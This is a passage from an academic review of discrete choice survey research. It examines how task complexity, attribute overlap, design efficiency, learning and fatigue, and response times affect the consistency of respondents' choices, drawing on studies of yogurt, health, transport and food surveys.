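Conlon, Dellaert and van Soest (2001), in *Complexity and Accuracy in Consumer Choice*, seem at first to contradict most of this. They asked 909 Dutch yogurt eaters to imagine buying dessert in a self-service restaurant. Everyone first completed the same eight tasks, each time choosing one of two yogurts or neither. The yogurts differed in up to seven attributes, such as price, fat and fruit content. The researchers then randomly assigned each person to one of six versions of a second set of eight tasks.

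They distinguished two kinds of complexity. The first is the amount of mental work, counted as the smallest number of steps, such as reading or comparing a level, that someone needs in order to find the best option with certainty. The count depends only on the number of options and attributes. The second is how the utilities are arranged, for which they used three measures:

- the variance of the attribute utilities within each option, which is high when an option is very good on some attributes and very bad on others;
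- the covariance between options, which is high when they are good and bad on the same attributes;
- the difference in total utility between options.

The outcome they explained was accuracy. One of their two measures compares the probability P of choosing the best of J options with the 1/J that random choice would achieve:

accuracy = (P − 1/J) / (1 − 1/J)

Accuracy is zero for random choice and one for perfect choice. If someone finds the best option 73% of the time, her accuracy is 0.46 with two options and 0.64 with four. The other measure is scaled the same way but uses utility instead of probability, so choosing the second-best yogurt lowers the score only slightly if it is nearly as good as the best.

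The number of steps had no significant effect on either measure of accuracy. All three measures of arrangement had significant effects in the direction Conlon and colleagues expected. Accuracy fell with variance and rose with covariance and with the difference in utility. They suggest that people notice how many options and attributes a task has and try harder when there are more, but do not notice how awkward the trade-offs are. They had no data on effort to test this.

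However, a larger utility difference raises accuracy even at a constant scale, so that result is weak evidence about noise. Conlon and colleagues also published an estimated scale for every task, and these estimates support a different conclusion about the number of steps. The last column averages the eight tasks in each row.

| Version | Yogurts | Attributes | Steps | Average scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
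| First eight tasks (everyone) | 2 | 7 | 41 | 1.08 |
| Control | 2 | 7 | 41 | 1.08 |
| Fewer attributes | 2 | 3 | 17 | 1.53 |
| One inferior yogurt added | 3 | 7 | 62 | 1.58 |
| Two yogurts added | 4 | 7 | 83 | 1.58 |
| Four yogurts added | 6 | 7 | 125 | 1.45 |
| Wider differences between levels | 2 | 7 | 41 | 0.85 |

Scale rose by about 40% when the number of attributes fell from seven to three, which agrees with Caussade and colleagues. It also rose by 35% to 47% when the tasks contained more yogurts, though it was slightly lower with six than with three or four, which resembles the curve that DeShazo and Fermo found. The count of steps combines these two effects, which run in opposite directions. Scale is high at 17 steps, low at 41 and high again from 62 upwards, so a straight line through the pattern is nearly flat, which probably explains much of the null result. The averages should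 be treated with some caution because each version had only 137 to 164 respondents and the versions also differ somewhat in how the utilities are arranged.

Even on the original measure, the null result does not hold for all tastes. Conlon and colleagues repeated the analysis for 500 simulated consumers with different tastes, and for 41% of them more steps significantly reduced the probability of choosing the best yogurt.

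The version with wider differences had the lowest scale. Its yogurts cost 1.30 or 2.10 guilders instead of 1.50 or 1.90, and the fat and fruit contents also lay further apart. Larger differences may make the trade-offs harder. But the low scale could also come from the model, in which a price difference of 80 cents matters exactly twice as much as one of 40 cents. If people react less than proportionally, the model overstates the utility gap, and the fitted scale falls even though people choose just as carefully. The same doubt applies to the effect of level range in Chile, unless the model there allowed for nonlinear utility.

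### What efficient designs demand

Wide differences between levels are attractive to a researcher who wants precise estimates from a small sample. A statistically efficient design is one that yields the most precise estimates for a given number of choices. For a pair of options that differ by Δx on some attribute, what one choice contributes to the precision of that attribute's weight, relative to the weight's size, is proportional to

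μ² · p(1 − p) · (Δx)²

where p is the probability of choosing the first option. The middle factor is largest when p is one half. If μ were a constant, the researcher should therefore look for near-ties between options that differ greatly on every attribute. Most people would find these the hardest comparisons of all. And if doubling all the differences halves the scale, the first and last factors cancel, p stays the same, and the researcher has gained nothing.

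In *Designing Discrete Choice Experiments*, Louviere, Islam and colleagues (2008) tested whether scale falls as designs become more efficient. They ran 44 experiments in two product categories, varying the number of attributes and how many levels differed. *Too many choices can spoil the research* (2008), a press summary from the University of Chicago, describes them as 22 questionnaires about ordering pizza and choosing holidays. The more efficient the design, the less consistent the choices were. This held regardless of the number of attributes and remained statistically significant after allowing for differences in taste between respondents.

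They attribute the loss to mental load, since efficient designs require more thought for each answer. This is plausible, but the experiments varied the designs, not the load. Contu describes an earlier comparison of three designs, in which Viney and colleagues (2005) found the most unexplained variance in the design that balanced the options' utilities, but the differences in scale between the designs were not significant.

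An efficient design can still be a good choice if it makes responses less consistent, because the required sample size depends on the product of p(1 − p) · (Δx)² and the square of scale. If a new design doubles p(1 − p) · (Δx)² and lowers scale by 20%, the product still rises by 28%. If scale falls by 30%, the gain is lost.

### Attribute overlap

Researchers can also move in the other direction and make some attributes the same for both options. For two flats, the utility gap is

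V_A − V_B = β₁(rent_A − rent_B) + β₂(size_A − size_B) + β₃(commute_A − commute_B)

If the rents are equal, the first term is zero whatever β₁ is, and the respondent has one fewer difference to weigh against the others. Recent economic models of comparison complexity also rest on the idea that options are easier to compare when they are more alike feature by feature.

Overlap also makes it harder to choose by a single attribute. In an ordinary task, a tenant who always takes the cheaper flat gives the researcher no information about how she values size or commute. When the rents are equal, she has to choose by another attribute.

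However, a task with equal rents contains no information about β₁. Without overlap, a survey with 21 pairs and five attributes contains 105 comparisons between different attribute levels, five in each task. If three attributes overlap in every task, only 42 remain.

Early evidence for a benefit from overlap was mixed. Mazzotta and Opaluch varied the number of differing attributes from two to six and found more noise in more complex choices. Contu reports that error variance rose once four or more attributes differed. Maddala and colleagues (2003) compared a design with almost no overlap to one with two overlapping attributes on average. They found different stated preferences but no difference in consistency or perceived difficulty.

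Jonker, Donkers and colleagues (2018) ran a much larger test in *Attribute level overlap (and color coding) can reduce task complexity*. They randomly assigned 3,320 Dutch adults to one of five versions of a survey with 21 tasks. In each task, respondents chose between two health states described by five attributes (mobility, self-care, usual activities, pain and anxiety), each with five levels. In three versions, three of the five attributes overlapped in each task.

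The versions also differed in colour. One scheme printed worse levels in darker shades of purple. Another highlighted the attributes that differed between the options, which requires some overlap, so no version had highlighting without overlap. The table gives scale and error variance relative to the version with neither overlap nor colour.

| Overlap | Colour | Dropped out during the tasks | Scale | Error variance |
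|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | None | 13.7% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| No | Shades of purple | 9.8% | 1.01 | 0.97 |
| Yes | None | 9.6% | 1.33 | 0.56 |
| Yes | Highlighted differences | 8.2% | 1.64 | 0.37 |
| Yes | Shades of purple | 7.3% | 1.67 | 0.36 |

Overlap alone raised scale by a third. A utility gap that led 73% of people to choose the better health state in the basic version would lead 79% to choose it with overlap, and 84% with overlap and shades of purple. Colour raised scale by about a quarter when there was overlap but didn't improve consistency otherwise, possibly because it mainly helps people see which attributes they can skip, and without overlap there are few or none.

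The true effect of overlap on consistency could be larger, because nearly twice as many people dropped out of the basic version as out of the one with overlap and shades of purple. Those who dropped out were older and slightly less educated on average. If they would have made noisier choices than the people who stayed, the basic version lost more of its noisiest respondents, and its choices look too consistent by comparison.

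To estimate scale, Jonker and colleagues assumed that the distribution of taste weights was the same in all five versions. They then relaxed this assumption and found that it did not hold exactly. With overlap, people put less weight on the first and last attributes on the list, which usually receive the most attention. Highlighting reduced the weight on moderate health problems and raised it on severe ones. Allowing for these differences in the average weights barely changed the estimated gains in consistency.

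Part of the gain could still come from respondents attending to more of the attributes. *Effect of level overlap and color coding on attribute non-attendance*, apparently based on the same experiment, estimates that respondents attended on average to two of the five attributes in the basic version, three with either overlap or colour coding, and four with both.

This kind of neglect can look like a low scale. If everyone ignores three attributes, but not the same three, each attribute has a weight of zero for 60% of people, and all the average weights shrink by about the same proportion. A check for proportional coefficients would not detect this. But attendance cannot be the whole explanation, because colour alone raised the number of attributes people attended to from two to three without changing scale.

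### Whether overlap pays for itself

The expression for the precision of a weight gives a rough answer. When three of five attributes overlap, each attribute differs in two fifths as many tasks, so the information about it falls to 0.4 times what it was. The one-third rise in scale multiplies that by 1.33², or 1.77, giving 0.71. By this estimate, overlap alone causes a net loss of information. With shades of purple as well, the factor is 1.67², or 2.78, and the result is 1.11, a small net gain. With highlighting instead, the result is 1.08.

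These figures leave out changes in p(1 − p), which could rise or fall. Having fewer attributes that differ narrows the utility gaps and moves p closer to one half, while a higher scale moves it away. The figures also leave out the people who finish the survey because it is easier, and the benefit of learning about attributes that people would otherwise ignore.

Jonker and colleagues reach a similar judgement by other means. They recommend overlap as a default but suspect that overlapping three of five attributes is more than ideal. They think Maddala and colleagues' experiment had too little overlap, and that the best amount lies between the two.

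### Differences in taste and the option to choose nothing

The studies agree more about the effect of attributes than about the effect of options. More attributes meant more noise in DeShazo and Fermo's surveys, in the Chilean survey and in the scales from the yogurt survey. Contu calls this result rather robust, but some of the measured effect may come from the models and not the respondents.

DeShazo and Fermo, like Caussade and colleagues, used models that gave all respondents the same taste weights. In such a model, a person who cares more about rent than average looks noisy whenever the rents differ. Suppose that the weight on each attribute varies between people with a standard deviation of 0.8 and that differing attributes differ by one unit. Each differing attribute then adds 0.64 to the unexplained variance of the utility gap, and the logit noise adds 3.29 at scale 1. The total is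 6.49 with five differing attributes and 4.57 with two. The analyst would conclude that reducing the number of differing attributes from five to two raises scale by about 19%, although no one has become more consistent.

The models in the yogurt and health surveys let taste weights vary between people, which removes most of this problem. Louviere and colleagues found that choices were still less consistent in efficient designs after the same correction. The evidence that large or numerous differences between options add noise is therefore stronger than it would be from the fixed-weight studies alone.

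Surveys also differ in whether people can decline to choose. Jonker and colleagues' respondents had to pick one of two health states, while yogurt buyers could choose not to buy. Contu cites several studies in which people chose the status quo more often when they found a task difficult. Suppose a fifth of respondents react to a hard survey by ticking "neither" every time. Their answers don't depend on the attributes, so a model that assumes everyone has the same preference for "neither" will produce coefficients closer to zero, which looks like extra noise. If that preference can vary between people in the model, the same answers can be attributed to taste, and the estimated scale may hardly fall.

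In an experiment that Contu describes, Pedersen and colleagues (2011) added a cost attribute to their tasks. This lowered scale among respondents who had to choose one of the options, but not among those who could decline. The number of options can also affect how often people decline. Far fewer people stayed with the status quo throughout the survey when Rolfe and Bennett (2009) offered three other options rather than two.

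## How consistency changes from the first choice task to the last

The experiments above mostly compare one version of a survey with another. Consistency can also change within a single survey. By the fifteenth task, a respondent knows the format better than she did at the start and may have a clearer idea of what she wants, but she may also be tired of comparing flats.

### Learning, fatigue and boredom

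In *Learning, fatigue and preference formation in discrete choice experiments*, Campbell, Boeri and colleagues (2015) distinguish institutional learning, which is getting used to the survey and its rules, from value learning, which is finding out one's own preferences. The idea of value learning goes back to the economist Charles Plott, who argued in 1996 that people discover stable preferences through practice, so their first answers may not reflect those preferences.

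| Process | Effect on scale | Effect on taste weights |
|---|---|---|
| Learning the format | Rises | None, unless she starts out with a shortcut |
| Discovering one's preferences | May rise as tastes settle | Change at first, then settle |
| Fatigue | Falls | None, unless she falls back on a shortcut |
| Boredom | Falls | None, unless she falls back on a shortcut |

Respondents make less effort and more mistakes when they are too tired to concentrate or too bored to want to. Their choices show the mistakes but not the cause, so Hess, Hensher and Daly (2012), in *Not bored yet*, consider tiredness and boredom impossible to tell apart in practice and call both fatigue. An experiment could perhaps separate them by giving some people a rest and others a bonus for careful answers.

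Even learning and fatigue are hard to separate when respondents take shortcuts. Suppose a respondent weighs rent, size and commute in the first few tasks but chooses on rent alone in the last few. She may have learned that she cares only about rent, or she may have become too tired to consider size and commute, and the taste weights change in the same way in both cases.

### Two models of position

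The simplest way to look for these effects is to give each position t its own scale μₜ in the logit formula, with μ₁ = 1 for the first task. A survey with 16 tasks then has 15 scales to estimate. The model can fit any pattern across tasks, but each scale is estimated from only one choice per person, so the estimates vary erratically from task to task.

The alternative is a smooth curve with two coefficients:

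ln μ = γ₁t + γ₂t²

In a hypothetical survey, t starts at 0 for the first task, γ₁ is 0.08 and γ₂ is −0.004. Scale peaks at t = 10, by the same formula as for the number of options, and ln μ there is 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4.

| t | Scale μ | Better option chosen at a utility gap of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 73% |
| 5 | 1.35 | 79% |
| 10 | 1.49 | 82% |
| 15 | 1.35 | 79% |
| 20 | 1.00 | 73% |
| 30 | 0.30 | 57% |

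Comparing the first task with the twenty-first (t = 20) shows no change in scale, and neither does comparing the first ten tasks with the last ten, because the curve is symmetrical. If the survey had stopped after eight tasks, scale would have risen throughout, reaching 1.44, and the researcher would have seen only learning. The last row shows that extending the curve is risky, because a quadratic that has begun to fall keeps falling faster, whether or not people's consistency does.

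### Why task order has to be random

If everyone sees the same tasks in the same order, the scale estimated for the fourth position also reflects anything peculiar to the fourth task. A sharp trade-off in that task would look like a lapse in attention. Worse, when everyone compares the same two flats at that position, their choices give only a single percentage, the share who chose the first flat, which isn't enough to estimate separate weights for rent, size and commute.

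Randomising the order for each respondent solves both problems, because every position then contains a mixture of all the tasks. Hess and colleagues used only surveys that did this, and they doubt that most earlier studies of fatigue did. One task can still influence the next, as when an ordinary flat looks expensive after a bargain, but randomisation keeps such influences from falling systematically on particular tasks.

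### Reliability and the weight of price in 21 commercial surveys

Johnson and Orme (1996), in *How Many Questions Should You Ask in Choice-Based Conjoint Studies?*, had an early chance to examine each task position separately because they worked for Sawtooth Software, whose survey program gave every respondent a different set of tasks. Its users contributed data from 21 market studies on products from beverages to airplanes. The studies had 50 to 1,205 respondents and 8 to 20 tasks per respondent, for a total of about 100,000 tasks.

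They measured reliability instead of estimating scale. They split each survey's respondents into two random halves, fitted a logit to each half and squared the correlation between the two sets of coefficients. Noisier choices bring the coefficients closer to zero, so sampling error makes up a larger share of the estimates and the two halves agree less. In the eight larger surveys with at least ten tasks, average reliability was 0.724 for the first five tasks and 0.737 for the next five. Across 20 surveys, reliability was 4% higher in the second half of the tasks than in the first, or 1% higher when larger samples were given more weight.

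The differences are small, and Johnson and Orme give no standard errors. A software vendor also has some interest in finding that its customers can ask respondents more questions. But given these figures, a large rise in noise within 20 tasks is unlikely.

The taste weights changed much more. In seven surveys with at least 300 respondents and ten tasks, brand was 1.93 times as important as price in the first task and 0.99 times as important in the tenth. Between the first and second half, the weight on brand fell in 14 of 18 surveys and the weight on price rose in 15. Johnson and Orme think people first use brand as a stand-in for other qualities and become better shoppers as they go along.

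Studies in which respondents had already done a different kind of preference exercise give this explanation some support. In those studies, the importance of brand relative to price fell by only 5% to 10%, compared with about 25% in the others. If tiredness had caused the shift, a longer session should have made it larger. However, the researchers did not assign the extra exercise at random, so the products or respondents may also have differed between the two sets of studies.

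The growing weight on price also complicates the reliability result. If people in both halves of a sample start to rely more on price, the two sets of coefficients will agree more closely even if each person's choices remain just as noisy.

### Nine samples with random task order

Much of the concern about long surveys comes from Bradley and Daly (1994), who found that scale fell significantly over a survey of up to 16 pairs. Hess and colleagues, including Daly, point out that this was one data set with an unusual design. The survey drew nine options for each respondent and paired them at random until the answers implied a complete ranking. People may have become bored with seeing the same options repeatedly. Because the survey ended once the ranking was complete, those still answering at the sixteenth pair were not necessarily typical of those who had started.

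Hess and colleagues therefore re-examined the question with five transport surveys, which they divided into nine samples. They fitted a plain logit, in which everyone has the same taste weights, and a mixed logit, in which the weights vary between people. The table shows the scale of the last task relative to the first.

| Sample | People | Tasks | Last-task scale, plain logit | Last-task scale, mixed logit |
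|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atlanta toll lanes, sample 1 | 1,563 | 8 | 1.00 | 1.15 |
| Atlanta toll lanes, sample 2 | 1,146 | 8 | 1.17 | 0.97 |
| Atlanta toll lanes, sample 3 | 1,110 | 8 | 1.23 | 1.17 |
| Rail time, cost and safety | 397 | 15 | 1.61 | 0.87 |
| Danish commuters | 472 | 8 | 1.21 | 2.91 |
| Danish non-commuters | 1,725 | 8 | 0.61 | 1.97 |
| Sydney commuters | 237 | 16 | 1.34 | 1.78 |
| Sydney non-commuters | 205 | 16 | 1.09 | 1.68 |
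| Second Australian city | 304 | 16 | 1.31 | 1.71 |

Only three of the 18 figures are below 1, whereas a general fatigue effect would put sixteen of them well below it. Of the three, only the 0.61 for Danish non-commuters differs significantly from 1. In that sample, scale had already dropped to 0.35 at the second task, too early for anyone to be tired. Hess and colleagues traced the drop to the first task, in which an unusually large number of people chose the option on the left. A habit of choosing the left option is easy to predict, so the model estimated a high scale for the first task, even though travel time had no significant effect on choices in that task.

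A comparison with the first task can also hide fatigue that sets in after a period of learning. The task sequences in the three Australian samples are long enough to check for this. In the mixed logit, the average scale over tasks 2–6, 7–11 and 12–16 was 1.32, 1.53 and 1.83 for Sydney commuters, 1.57, 2.05 and 1.79 for Sydney non-commuters, and 1.63, 2.05 and 2.10 in the other city. Scale fell towards the end only among the Sydney non-commuters, and the fall was small compared with the uncertainty of the individual estimates.

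Letting scale vary by task position hardly affected willingness to pay. Among Danish commuters, the value of an hour of travel time fell from 55.5 to 53.4 kroner, and in the first Atlanta sample it changed by a cent. This is expected when task order is random, because changes in noise are unrelated to the attributes and largely cancel out of the ratio used to calculate willingness to pay. The results are less reassuring for surveys with a fixed task order.

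The taste weights were not stable. In eight of the nine samples, a separate set of weights for each task in the sequence fitted significantly better than common weights with a varying scale. The test treats one person's choices as independent, which they are not, so it may overstate the evidence. Most of the changes looked random, but people often relied less on the position or label of an option as the survey went on. In the rail survey they became more sensitive to time, cost and safety, by different amounts. Hess and colleagues read this as possible evidence that people were learning what they wanted.

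Whether people answer by mail or online may also matter. Hess and colleagues report that Savage and Waldman (2008) found that only online respondents gave worse answers as the tasks went on. This might be because people can put down a paper form and return to it later. But the Atlanta respondents also answered online, and the plain logit shows no decline in any of the three samples, so online surveys do not always tire people within eight tasks.

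### Differences between people

For some samples, the two columns of the table show changes in opposite directions. In the rail survey, scale rises by 61% in the plain logit and falls by 13% in the mixed logit, though neither change is statistically significant. For Danish non-commuters, scale falls in the plain logit and rises in the mixed logit.

One reason is that a plain logit treats differences in taste as noise, as it did in the surveys that varied the number of attributes. Suppose these differences add 3.29 to the variance of the utility gap, as much as the logit noise does at scale 1. If every person's scale then doubles, the variance from noise drops to 0.82, but the variance from taste stays at 3.29. The total falls from 6.58 to 4.11, so the scale estimated by the plain logit rises by only about 27%. If people's tastes also come to differ more from one another as they discover them,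 the estimated scale may even fall while each person becomes more consistent.

Czajkowski, Giergiczny and Greene (2014) also revisited learning and fatigue while allowing for unobserved differences in taste and scale. Position effects remained, and Campbell and colleagues reported that the first choice still gave different values and a different scale from later ones.

Campbell and colleagues allowed the pattern of change to differ between people. Their 624 respondents in Ireland and Northern Ireland each completed 16 tasks about saving rare fish in Lough Melvin, a lake on the border. In each task they could choose either of two conservation schemes, both of which cost money, or choose to do nothing. The researchers tried several ways of dividing the survey into phases, and the best fit came from eight early tasks, four middle ones and four late ones.

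When scale was assumed to change in the same way for all respondents, it was 1.10 in the early phase and 0.88 in the late phase, relative to the middle phase. Only the late drop was statistically significant, and it looks like mild fatigue across the whole sample.

They then allowed seven patterns. In one, nothing changes. In three, taste weights differ from the middle phase early, late or both, and in the other three the scale differs instead. The model assigns 66% of people to the stable pattern, about 17% to patterns with changing weights and about 18% to patterns with changing scale. The patterns with changes therefore cover about a third of the sample, although the abstract says that "a small subset" may show learning and fatigue.

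Compared with a model with no position effects, letting everyone's scale follow one path raised the log likelihood by 8 points, and allowing the seven patterns raised it by 388. Estimates of what people would pay to save one species also rose, from around 25 euros to around 40, whereas the values in the transport surveys were stable.

But the patterns may not describe learning and fatigue. The model gives everyone the same weight on cost in the middle phase. For people whose weights change, the cost weight is roughly 40 times as large in the early phase as in the middle phase, and 60 times as large in the late phase. The stable pattern would badly describe someone who picks the cheaper scheme in all 16 tasks, while the pattern with different early and late weights would fit 12 of her 16 choices. The model would probably classify her as someone who learned and then got tired, although she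 never changed her behaviour.

The same problem affects scale. In the patterns where scale changes, choices are noisiest in the middle. They are far less noisy early on and also less noisy at the end, though the late estimate is very imprecise. Learning followed by fatigue would instead make the middle choices the least noisy. People with unusually firm tastes throughout could produce this result, so a third is better read as an upper range for this sample than as a count of people who learned or tired.

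### Scale that changes within a person

Dividing the survey into phases in advance assumes that everyone who changes does so at the same point. Castelein, Fok and Paap (2020), in *A multinomial and rank-ordered logit model with inter- and intra-individual heteroscedasticity*, a discussion paper from the Tinbergen Institute in the Netherlands, drop this assumption. In their model each person has her own taste weights, which stay fixed, and is in one of three states at each task:

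- learning, with a scale of 0;
- accurate, with a scale of 1;
- fatigued, with a scale of 0.

(They write the scale as σ, a multiplier on the noise and the inverse of μ, so σ is infinite in the first and last states.) When μ is 0, every answer is a lapse, as random as a coin toss. After each task a person either stays in her state or moves to the next one on the list, with probabilities that the model estimates, and she can't go back. This is called a hidden Markov model because nobody observes the states directly and the chance of moving depends only on the present state.

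The model labels noise as learning or fatigue entirely by when it occurs. If someone's first four answers contradict the taste weights that fit her other 14, the model gives a high probability to her having started in the learning state. Fatigue becomes the more probable label if the contradictions come at the end.

Castelein and colleagues applied the model to a Dutch survey with 18 tasks in random order. In each task, people chose which of two meals they would eat regularly, given the price, taste, cooking time and health effects. One group saw a simple rating of how healthy each meal was. A second saw calories, saturated fat and sodium, with an explanation of what counts as healthy, and a third saw the same information without the explanation.

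| Health information | People | Start in the learning state | Average stay there, in tasks | Chance of tiring after an accurate task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple rating | 1,206 | 17% | 5.4 | 0.3% |
| Nutrients, explained | 1,154 | 22% | 5.4 | 0.4% |
| Nutrients, not explained | 1,185 | 27% | 6.2 | 0.5% |

More people started in the learning state when the information was harder to use. The difference between the first and third groups is more than twice its standard error, but the differences in fatigue are too small to be certain of. If task complexity mainly lengthens learning, its effect on noise should be largest at the start of a survey.

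The estimates also show how average noise can stay flat while different people produce it for different reasons. In the first group, about 19% of people answer at random in the first task, nearly all because they are still learning. By the ninth task the share is down to about 6%, half of them learning and half fatigued. In the eighteenth and last task the share is still about 6%, so average noise has hardly changed, but almost all of these people are now fatigued.

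A model with one scale per position does not capture this. For the first group, it fits worse than the model with states, even though it has 61 parameters rather than 48. It does worse than even a model with constant scale on the Bayesian information criterion, which penalises extra parameters heavily.

Position-specific scales can bias the taste weights as well. Castelein and colleagues simulated 1,000 people making 15 choices with no learning or fatigue, and expressed the weights in units of the least noisy position, as they did with the real data. A true weight of 1.00 came out at 1.17 on average, because the position with the highest estimated scale is usually one where chance has inflated the estimate. When the simulated people learned and tired at different times, the same model gave 0.94 and a model with constant scale gave 0.76. The model with states gave 1.00, but its assumptions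 exactly matched how those data were simulated.

People may not choose at random while they learn. The model keeps each person's weights fixed, so someone who judged meals by taste at first and by health later would look random in the early tasks. The learning state therefore probably includes some people who were discovering their preferences, as well as those still working out the format. The model also cannot represent someone who loses concentration for three tasks and then recovers.

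### Counting contradictory choices

All these models infer noise from how well estimated taste weights predict choices. In *A Systematic Test for Identifying Inconsistency, Learning and Fatigue Effects*, a paper from the Canadian transport research centre CIRRELT, Rezaei and Patterson (2015) instead look for contradictions between the same person's choices.

Suppose our respondent accepts a commute that is 20 minutes longer in return for 50 euros off the rent. She should then also accept 10 extra minutes for a saving of 100 euros, since that offer is better in both respects. If she turns it down in a later task, the two choices conflict. The test compares all of a person's choices in this way and counts, for each choice, how many of the others it conflicts with. Rezaei and Patterson call the average count at each position in the sequence the degree of inconsistency. The test allows tastes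 to differ between people and shows which answers conflict.

They applied the test to three Canadian surveys and compared the results with a separate scale for each position.

| Survey | People | Tasks | Average conflicts, first task | Average conflicts, last task | Scale after the first task (first = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roundabouts for pedestrians | 501 | 6 | 0.116 | 0.108 | 1.22 to 1.36 |
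| Neighbourhoods | 405 | 6 | 0.020 | 0 | 0.86 to 1.11 |
| Freight carriers | 393 | 18 | 1.23 | 1.47 | 0.69 to 0.93 |

In the roundabout survey, conflicts fell to 0.094 by the fourth task and then rose slightly, which Rezaei and Patterson interpret as learning followed by fatigue. They see slight learning in the neighbourhood survey and fatigue in the freight survey. The two methods give roughly similar results for the roundabout and freight surveys, where the correlations between the number of conflicts and the inverse of the scale are 0.79 and 0.65, respectively. In the neighbourhood survey, the two methods' results differ for the first task.

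None of the three surveys provides strong evidence of a position effect. Rezaei and Patterson write at one point that they reject equal variances, but their test statistics of 7.4, 3.0 and 20.8 are all below the critical values of 11.1, 11.1 and 27.6. In the freight survey, most of the fall in scale comes immediately after the first task, whereas fatigue would be expected to cause a gradual decline. Scale averages 0.85 over tasks 2 to 9 and 0.82 over tasks 10 to 18. In the Dutch meal survey, choices were also noisier in the second task than in the first in all three groups. Castelein and colleagues suspect that some people try hard once and then stop.

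Counting conflicts also has weaknesses. Each conflict involves two choices and counts against both, so a careless answer in task 17 can make a careful one in task 2 look inconsistent. A tired person who always takes the lowest rent will produce no conflicts. Someone whose tastes change halfway through may contradict her earlier choices without answering carelessly. Comparing conflicts among the late tasks with conflicts between early and late ones would help distinguish changed tastes from noise, but Rezaei and Patterson report only the average for each position.

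### Why scale changes so little

Several other studies that Hess and colleagues review did find that scale rises and then falls. Hu (2006) put the end of learning at the sixth task, and Caussade and colleagues put it at the ninth. Raffaelli and colleagues (2009) found learning through the first ten of 16 tasks. Phillips and colleagues (2002) found lower scale in the second half of a 12-task survey, but Holmes and Boyle (2005) found higher scale in the last of four tasks than in the first. Bateman and colleagues (2008) got their most reliable answers from the last of 16 tasks.

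Learning and fatigue could cancel out, as they do in the second half of the Dutch survey, but this is more plausible when both effects are weak or confined to a few people. If both were strong in most people, they would have to proceed at the same pace to keep scale constant at every position. Otherwise scale would visibly peak, as in the invented example, and the surveys with random order do not regularly show such a peak.

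The Dutch estimates support this. Only about 5% of the first group were fatigued at the last task. With a utility gap of 1, their random answers would lower the share choosing the better option from 73% to 72%, which a survey of a few hundred people has little chance of detecting at any single task position. Some tired people may also quit, which removes their noise from the later tasks. Castelein and colleagues kept the answers of people who dropped out after two or more tasks, but the choices those people never made can't count towards fatigue.

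Most of these surveys are also short. Johnson and Orme's respondents needed about five minutes for 20 tasks. The main exception in the review is a 96-task study by Brazell and Louviere (1996), in which scale rose and then fell. In the Dutch survey, 0.3% of accurate respondents began answering at random after each task. If that rate continued, about a quarter of them would be answering at random after 100 tasks. An 18-task survey cannot show whether the rate would stay that low in sessions of hundreds of judgements.

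## Response times, reported difficulty and questions with a known best answer

Suppose the estimated scale in a survey falls from 1 to 0.7 between the first task and the last. Respondents may have put in less effort, faced more awkward trade-offs, switched to a decision rule that the model doesn't contain, or started to care about something the survey left out. Any of these changes lowers the estimated scale, so an analyst can't conclude from the fall that respondents put in less effort, even if the model fits well.

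Other evidence depends less on the fitted model. It includes what people report about a choice, how long they take, whether they find the right answer when there is one, and whether they answer the same way twice. These measures need not agree, even in theory. *Measuring Choice Difficulty* (Chambers, Masatolioglu and colleagues, 2026) analyses a person who chooses between two options with imperfect information. It shows that how much her understanding is worth to her, how random her choices are and how confident she is of being right are in general unrelated. For example, someone who knows only that one of two medicines is very slightly more likely to work will choose it every time, so her choices contain no randomness, but her confidence is barely above 50%. The three measures agree under extra conditions, one set of which covers familiar models such as the logit.

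### What people report

In *Subjective Choice Difficulty as a Context Effect in Stated Preference Surveys*, Duquette, Cameron and DeShazo (2009) let respondents rate the difficulty of their choices. Earlier studies had relied on features of the task, such as the number of attributes, which are the same for everyone. But difficulty also depends on what a person cares about. Choosing between two flats that differ in rent, size and commute is easy for a tenant who cares only about rent and hard for one who cares about all three.

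*Subjective choice difficulty in stated choice tasks*, which appears to summarize the same project, reports that the usual measures of complexity did not fully explain the difficulty ratings in a survey about health risks. The ratings also depended on how similar the options were in utility and on the limits of people's mental resources, and these influences interacted. Similarity in utility depends on taste weights, and the noise in the choices may depend on difficulty, so Duquette and colleagues estimated difficulty and choice together. Their use of the ratings therefore still relies partly on the choice model. The project's paper was suspended before publication, so its result deserves less weight than a refereed one.

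Another drawback of ratings is that they capture only how difficult a choice feels. Someone who ticks the first option without reading will find every task easy. Enke and Shubatt (2023), in *Quantifying Lottery Choice Complexity*, could compare perceived with actual difficulty because their problems had right answers. Participants chose wrongly 27% of the time on average but put their chance of error at 18%. Across problems, the correlation between actual and expected error rates was 0.49. The middle half of actual error rates ranged from 14% to 38%, while the middle half of expected rates ranged from 13% to 22%. People had some sense of which problems were harder but underestimated how much harder they were.

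Feit (2009), in *Extending the Generalized Multinomial Logit Model*, reanalysed a survey about personal computers and let each respondent's noise depend on her age and self-rated expertise. Self-rated experts chose more consistently, and older respondents less consistently. (Feit's "error scale" is the inverse of μ, so experts have a lower error scale.) Feit regards both results as preliminary, and her tests suggest that the model requires more respondents and more choices per person than commercial surveys usually provide. People who call themselves experts may also simply care more about computers, which would look the same in their choices as less noise.

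### Fast and slow answers

Online surveys can record response times at almost no cost, but these times are an ambiguous measure of effort because both fast and slow answers have several possible explanations.

| Answer | If the choice is consistent | If the choice is noisy |
|---|---|---|
| Fast | One flat is clearly better, or she knows the market well | She clicked without reading |
| Slow | She weighed every attribute carefully | The flats are about equally good, or she was interrupted |

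Experiments since the 1930s have found that people tend to take longer to choose between two options they like about equally, and some reward-learning methods use this to infer the size of the utility gap between options. *Response-times and subjective complexity of food choices*, a web experiment in three countries, relates the time people take to the complexity of the choice. If difficulty affects time and time affects accuracy, a simple comparison of fast and slow answers mixes the two effects. People also tend to speed up as they work through a survey, so faster answers near the end may reflect practice rather than fatigue.

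Börger (2016), in *Are Fast Responses More Random?*, used a British survey about an offshore wind farm to check whether response time reflected effort. Respondents who paid more attention to the attributes took longer, whether he measured attention by their own reports or inferred it from their choices. When he let scale depend on response time, longer times went with less random choices, but extremely long times went with more random ones. This pattern remained after he controlled for respondents' stated certainty. Response time did not systematically change the estimated welfare values, but those estimates were more precise when people took longer.

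In *The link between response time and preference, variance and processing heterogeneity*, Campbell, Mørkbak and Olsen (2018) got a different result for fast answers. They asked 592 Danes to choose 12 times between two jars of honey and a standard imported jar. Respondents took five minutes on average to make all 12 choices, with times ranging from 1.4 to 28 minutes. The researchers grouped people by total time and fitted 90 models with different combinations of tastes, scales and rules about which jars people considered. They averaged the results, giving more weight to the models that fitted better.

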